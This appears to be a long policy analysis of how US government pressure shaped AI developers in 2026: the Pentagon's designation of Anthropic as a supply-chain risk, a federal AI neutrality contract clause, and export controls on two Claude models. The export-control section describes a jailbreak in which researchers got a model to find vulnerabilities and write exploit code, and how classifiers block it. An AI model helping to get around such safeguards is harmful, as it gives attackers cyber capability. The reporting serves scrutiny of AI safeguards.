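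Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the disagreement became public. She also thought the government had conceded in a later filing that signing would not have spared Anthropic, because officials feared it would secretly alter its models anyway.

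The majority is probably right about what triggered the penalty. On 24 February Hegseth named the term he wanted, the deadline and the penalty, and the penalty followed within days of the refusal. But in his memo Michael also gave the company's public statements as a reason, and Hegseth's announcement was full of anger at its rhetoric. A company that refused quietly would still have lost the contract, but it might well have avoided a designation.

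The § 4713 designation remains in force. In September, after Lin's ruling, Michael said the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

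### The argument over a supplier's veto

The department's case starts from the fact that soldiers rely on their equipment, and a model that refuses a task during an operation could get people killed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Testing the current model doesn't fully address this concern, because a developer can add restrictions to the next one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

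Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the proposal was a poor one, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

There is also a democratic argument for the government's side, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

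Anthropic's case rests mainly on what its models can and cannot do. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. Anthropic has watched its models fail in training and testing, so it may know of weaknesses that a buyer would discover only in use. Anthropic also believed AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

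Nor was Anthropic trying to hold the department hostage. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the statement. If that was accurate, the two limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do. But intentions can change, which is a good reason to want a limit in writing and also why the department did not want to be bound by one.

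The department's argument is a strong reason to buy from someone else but a much weaker one to designate the company a security risk, especially after the company had offered an orderly exit. The best defence of the designation is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending the department's direct contract would not have removed it. Ordinary contract terms might have dealt with that, but Lin found nothing in the record about which less drastic measures the department had considered.

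### What other developers accepted

The department could turn to other vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that many of them had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" and called much of the two parties' messaging about it lies. He had just lost the customer to a direct competitor, so his memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works. A working technical safeguard would still differ from Anthropic's two limits, which depended on the department keeping its word, because it could block a request that the contract allowed.

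A developer could therefore accept the all-lawful-uses term and still supply a model that refuses some lawful uses. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, such a built-in refusal could count as manipulation, so a developer that moves its limits from the contract into the model may risk the same designation.

Hegseth's January instruction covered all contracts for AI services, so Google and xAI faced the same demand as OpenAI in any new contract with the department. Signing such a contract would not by itself show that the demand changed a developer's policy, because the developer may never have meant to forbid autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

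Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, in their personal capacities.

### What changed, and what refusal cost

The clearest effect was on Anthropic's terms of use. According to the undisputed court record, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions in response to the department's demand. The effect was limited because the talks collapsed before the two sides agreed on a new contract.

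Claude Gov was a bigger step, since it gave one group of customers separate models with weaker monitoring. But Anthropic built it before the department demanded a contract term allowing all lawful uses, so the wish to win government business explains it better than any threat does. There is no clear sign that the department's demands changed the Claude models everyone else uses.

The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. In its court filings, the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the dispute. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food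 and Drug Administration.

Anthropic gave these figures while trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm. They are also based on all of the restrictions standing, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin blocked within a month. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The company's total revenue doesn't show which description is more accurate, because it also reflects demand for new models and, in June, export controls on two of them.

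The government weakened its threat by continuing to want Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about working together on it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying Mythos.

Anthropic was an unusually hard company to sway with a purchasing threat. It knew the penalty before it refused, and it regarded the two limits as part of the reason it was founded. Few suppliers would care as much about a clause in their terms of use. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives those members more reason to fear it. The next developer to face this demand may drop its limits before negotiations start, and outsiders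 would probably never hear about it.

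## Do civilian purchasing rules reach into model training?

US civilian purchasing rules now formally cover model training. Since October 2026, a standard contract clause has required companies that sell language models to the government to make "reasonable efforts" to train them to answer factually. No frontier developer appears to have said that it trained a model differently because of the clause or the orders behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish tests for political bias in late 2025, a few months after President Trump told agencies to buy only "unbiased" models, but other explanations fit the timing at least as well.

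### From an executive order to a developer

Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. An executive order binds federal agencies rather than companies, so it affects a developer only through its contracts with agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to tell agencies how to apply the order in those contracts. Its director signed the guidance, memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

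The memo repeats two principles from the order. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

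The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the government buys through, then wrote clause 552.239-7001 to put these principles into its own contracts. The company that signs is often a reseller, or a software firm that has built a product on someone else's model. The clause relies on "flowdown" to reach the developer, meaning that the signing company must put the same terms into its contracts with its suppliers.

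The flowdown step is the weakest part of the chain. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, a law firm's commentary on the first draft, describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its AI provider's compliance, but its only agreement with that provider is a set of click-through terms it can't negotiate. A contractors' association told GSA that firms in this position cannot "guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. OMB also acknowledges in its memo that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

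### Vendors mark their own work

Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- the model's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this for their other customers. An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy, which outputs the filters block, and how the model scored on the vendor's own bias tests. The memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

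A vendor could satisfy much of this with documents it already has. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and decide how much detail to give. Users' complaints about biased answers also go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them.

Hickok's best evidence is xAI's model, Grok, which was an obvious first case if officials intended to enforce the neutrality principle. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, sent OMB examples of Grok promoting a "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa and repeating talking points from Holocaust denial. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok anyway. xAI's updated documentation for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

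Hickok was writing only two weeks after the deadline for agencies to update their policies, so it was early to expect enforcement. Under the memo, agencies should write its requirements into contracts as material terms, which helps them terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. But they need to add those terms to existing contracts, such as the 18-month deal xAI signed in September 2025, only where practicable or before extending them.

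### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft went well beyond OMB's memo. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", which seem to include most acceptable use policies.

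GSA specified in the March draft that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A contractor might have had to switch off a classifier or rewrite the model's standing instructions, but it could apparently have kept any refusals the developer had trained into the model.

In the June draft, GSA largely stopped trying to remove developers' safeguards. It replaced the licence and the ban on refusals with terms that limited the government to the purposes of each contract and to features already commercially available. But the draft tightened the neutrality duty, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors now had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, and GSA started to regulate training by listing the selection of training data and fine-tuning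 among the ways ideology might get into a model.

GSA then softened the clause again in the final text, which took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure for it |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must "ensure" it, including in training | Ban on embedding ideological judgments removed |
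| Suppliers covered | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four kinds of supplier, including developers | Subcontractors that work on the AI and handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs after termination | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

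GSA issued the October text as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before it goes through formal rulemaking. It planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November.

### What a vendor must now do

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main duties. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to respond to requests for factual information or analysis, and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Under the same sentence, the model "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, that last duty is not limited to "reasonable efforts", although no current model could meet it every time.

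A frontier developer probably does enough already to meet the accuracy duty, because it would lose customers if its models gave wrong answers. The wording also makes it easy for vendors to do more, since they can "configure" a model for government users by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question, without changing the weights.

The contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it perform worse or less truthfully. This is the duty most relevant to safety, because a developer that loosened its safeguards would have to tell at least one customer. But the government can't veto the change, and a reseller can't report a change the developer hasn't told it about.

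The government may run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. In Burnat and Davidson's model of purchasing, independent checks like these lead vendors to do more than complete paperwork. GSA's tests could have that effect if the agency runs them often and vendors can't train for them. Under the earlier drafts, GSA could keep its benchmarks secret, though the June version required it to reveal them if it used the results against a vendor.

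The government could also use the tests to pressure vendors politically. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who says she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. The government can suspend a model at any time, so an official could make a credible threat without proving bias.

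### Does the clause override a developer's own terms?

The any-lawful-purpose licence seems to be permanently gone. GSA removed it in June, and Will's account of the October changes does not mention its return. The clause still takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policies, terms of service or click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

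That matters much less without the licence. Suppose a developer's acceptable use policy bans facial recognition. The ban would have conflicted directly with a right to use the model for every lawful purpose, but it doesn't obviously conflict with a duty to make the model accurate. The developer could probably keep the ban unless the agency's contract specifically called for facial recognition.

A conflict over data is more likely. Both drafts barred vendors from training models on government data, which would override any terms that let a developer train on its customers' prompts. This ban is the most concrete limit on training that GSA proposed, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised not to train on business customers' data by default.

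The October text also may not cover developers whose models someone else hosts. Wiley reports that a "subcontractor" is now a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. That would cover a developer that runs the model on its own servers, but it may not cover one that never sees the data because a cloud company runs the model. The duty to make reasonable efforts in training would then fall on a contractor that did not train the model and has no way to train it.

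### The political-bias tests of late 2025

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* on 9 October 2025, between Trump's order and OMB's memo. Its researchers wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded to range from charged liberal to charged conservative. An OpenAI model then graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the answering model's own or covering one side more fully.

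The models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced the most bias. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to actual users showed any political bias, partly because few people ask it about politics.

Anthropic followed on 13 November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that requested the same task from opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A Claude model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

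Hickok's objection to self-assessment applies to both tests, since each company wrote its own questions and graded the answers with its own model. Anthropic did publish its method so that others could run the test, and it reported that two competitors had done better. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic's test measures balance, not truth, so a model that made equally bad arguments for both sides could score well even though it would violate the first of the order's two principles.

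### Did the order cause them?

Neither company cited the order or federal contracts as a reason for its test. OMB's memo came out after both tests, so it is unlikely to have prompted them. Anthropic's test may even have influenced the memo, whose example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier.

The models' release dates suggest that the July order did not have a large effect on training, though it could have been a cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Both companies must have done nearly all of the training before Trump signed the order on 23 July. Anthropic had two months to respond before it released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and that model scored no better than Opus 4.1.

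Developers were also working on political balance before the order. In March 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude 3 in its system prompt to help people express widely held views even if it disagreed with them. In February 2025, OpenAI revised its published rules for model behaviour to tell its models to take an objective point of view by default. Two months later, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was correcting this in Llama. Llama 4 nonetheless scored low on Anthropic's test. All three companies had a commercial reason to work on political balance, because people of every political persuasion use their products.

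The effect of political pressure is harder to separate from that of purchasing rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly attacked Anthropic in October 2025. A week later Amodei published a statement rejecting claims that the company's models were unusually biased, and Anthropic released its test the next month. The company may well have wanted to answer its critics in the administration, a motive it would have had even without a purchasing rule.

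At most, the order affected the timing of the two publications, and both concern only the testing stage. It probably made both companies more eager to publish evidence of neutrality, but there is no good sign that it changed how they trained their models.

### How much federal money is at stake?

Direct civilian sales are tiny. Under 2025 deals with GSA, OpenAI charged $1 and xAI charged each agency $0.42, according to Hickok. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. Even OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department, which largely falls outside these rules, was capped at $200 million, about 1% of that revenue.

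These figures understate what the government is worth to a developer. They leave out sales through Microsoft and other resellers, and a company that charges the government a dollar presumably hopes to charge more later. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that a government can cause losses far beyond the value of its contracts. But losing civilian contracts would not by itself justify an expensive retraining run, especially if a new system prompt would satisfy the buyer.

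Companies that depend more on government sales have more to lose. Palantir, which offers other developers' models on its platform, urged GSA to withdraw the June draft. Companies like Palantir can choose which model to offer and how to configure it, but they can't change how its developer trained it.

### California's competing order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on state purchasing on 30 March 2026. It gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. The certifications would require companies to explain how they prevent their systems from producing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and how they guard against harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also told state officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk.

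California's list is closer to the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent. A vendor could also show more easily that it had added a filter for illegal images than that a model was free of ideology. But the certifications would share the main weakness of OMB's memo, because vendors would again be describing their own policies.

The two buyers may also want different things from the same model. A federal official might call something ideology that California treats as protection against discrimination. OMB's memo suggests that agencies ask vendors about changes made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which on a plain reading includes California. For a developer facing conflicting demands, writing two system prompts would be far cheaper than training two models.

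## What changed when the US put two Anthropic models under export control?

In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to change a safeguard on a frontier model within 18 days. Neither European standards nor civilian purchasing rules are known to have done this. The US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign access to two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. By the time the department lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and promised the government more access to future models. The underlying model seems to have stayed the same. OpenAI also restricted the release of its next model at the government's request. It is much less clear whether these changes made people safer.

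### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests.

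Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can therefore succeed but unlock only the probably harmless behaviour inside this margin.

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the research, according to Gizmodo.

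Accounts of what happened next differ. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and it takes effect at once. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried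 by News Times (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, the company objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

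### How the controls came off

Officials and the company then negotiated daily. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with a dozen questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. He allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved users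 at any time.

Officials had a separate worry about Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. A list of approved customers would address that worry in a way that a better classifier on Fable 5 would not.

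On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, so officials kept some say over who received it after the legal requirement had ended.

### What Anthropic says it changed

The most specific change is a new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifier also wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests, which Anthropic said it would work to reduce. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to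 Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Early access: when a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen government offices can test it and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's staff on hand to help.
- Information sharing: Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will let it test the fixes.
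- Joint research: Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- A common standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic has also begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. A scale like this might have helped in June, when the company and the government had no shared way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. But the scale isn't neutral, because Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if,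 as Anthropic says, it gave attackers nothing that existing tools didn't.

### Why this counts as a traced change

Anthropic presents the classifier as part of its response to the government's order, so the change can be traced to that order. The company also lost its two newest models for more than two weeks, then brought Fable 5 back with a safeguard that hinders paying customers.

The order probably explains the speed of the fix, and perhaps also why Anthropic accepted more false alarms to get it. The main rival explanation is that Amazon's report would have led to the same fix without any order. Anthropic would probably have fixed the jailbreak eventually, since it has repaired such weaknesses voluntarily before, including those that the US and British testing offices found in 2025. But it regarded this jailbreak as a minor one that reached only the safety margin. It also resisted requests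 to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic changed a safeguard, not the underlying model. It could train a new classifier without touching Fable 5's weights, and it did not report changing them. It would have had little time to do more, since pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model, and Lutnick let approved customers use it again four days before he released Fable 5.

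Much of Fable 5's protection also predates the order. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. It had also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks, which some customers disliked. The export controls led Anthropic to add one classifier to a system it had already built for its own reasons.

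The cause of the four commitments is less clear. Lutnick mentions a promise to cooperate in his second letter, so the controls evidently played some part. But Anthropic had been letting government testers examine its models before release for nearly two years, and it said the commitments partly reflected that work. Bove suggests another motive, that Anthropic wanted to avoid open hostility with the administration because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is only partly a rival explanation, because investors were likely to worry that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again.

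### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS, the department's export-control office, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

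The military-intelligence rule is a strange basis for an order that covered every foreign national in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly before, but usually to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers.

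A more basic difficulty is that nothing resembling an export took place. A person abroad who uses Claude sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

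US law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law counts this as an export to that person's home country. But the technology has to be released, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not enough.

The government could answer that access to a model does gradually give the technology away, because a foreign developer can ask Claude a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Export rules let companies give foreign nationals in the US a finished program, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing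 the program a release of its source code, distillation shouldn't make access to Claude a release of the model.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count, and the user does receive that answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, so foreigners could no longer use Fable 5 even to proofread a letter. To justify a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

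Other departments did not formally review the order. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed this at a House hearing in July and argued that an is-informed letter did not require such a review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler's answer may not settle whether the 2018 Act requires interagency review and public notice before Commerce controls an emerging technology, a question the four House members had raised.

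Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case "was never just about Legion", in comments her firm republished as *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. But the court never ruled on whether using a model can be an export, and Commerce can make that argument again.

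### Did the order reduce any danger?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 away did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in the report.

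The government described a much more serious problem. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. His account is in tension with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have held that view and still found this jailbreak alarming, but officials published no assessment showing this.

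On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. It had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government could easily have contradicted it. Still, its test isn't conclusive, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do. Haiku 4.5 can match Fable 5 on an easy exploit and fail on a hard one, and a foreign intelligence service would have had more time to experiment than Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's most important claim, that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

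Even if the danger was real, the order was badly matched to it. It covered a Canadian lawyer but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using the model to defend their networks. Rozenshtein also points out that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

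Foreign developers used the order to market their own models. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". These companies must have built their models before June, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. But a customer who switches to a downloaded model also loses Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring.

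The direct safety benefit was probably small. Anthropic closed one narrow gap but caused more false alarms, and defenders went two weeks without a useful tool. The promise of early access could turn out to matter more, because government testers can find more flaws in a developer's safeguards if they have enough time with the next model before its public release.

### Security or leverage?

Some observers doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order, which came three and a half months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its last limits on military use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* presented the view that officials were not especially frightened of the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth supported this theory by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right about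 Anthropic. The administration also reportedly had no initial plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities.

There is decent evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a problem. Within two weeks the government was restricting OpenAI as well, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes to show that Anthropic was not being singled out. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

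Officials were most likely genuinely worried, and quicker to threaten because of the earlier quarrel. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had been asked first and had refused. If officials had mainly wanted to punish the company, they probably would not have relented after 18 days. They more plausibly wanted leverage than revenge, because the government got concessions that had little to do with Amazon's jailbreak, such as computing power for joint research.

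### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked a developer to limit a model before its release.

OpenAI complied the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request, and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The group was about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called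 the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the decision as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted."

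This change to the release can be traced to the government, and OpenAI's evident annoyance makes its account more believable. The company also gave a safety reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model. But Altman's remark about an open launch suggests that OpenAI would not have restricted the first release this tightly on its own. There is no sign that the government changed GPT-5.6's training or safeguards. OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking the model's defences and strengthening them before the preview.

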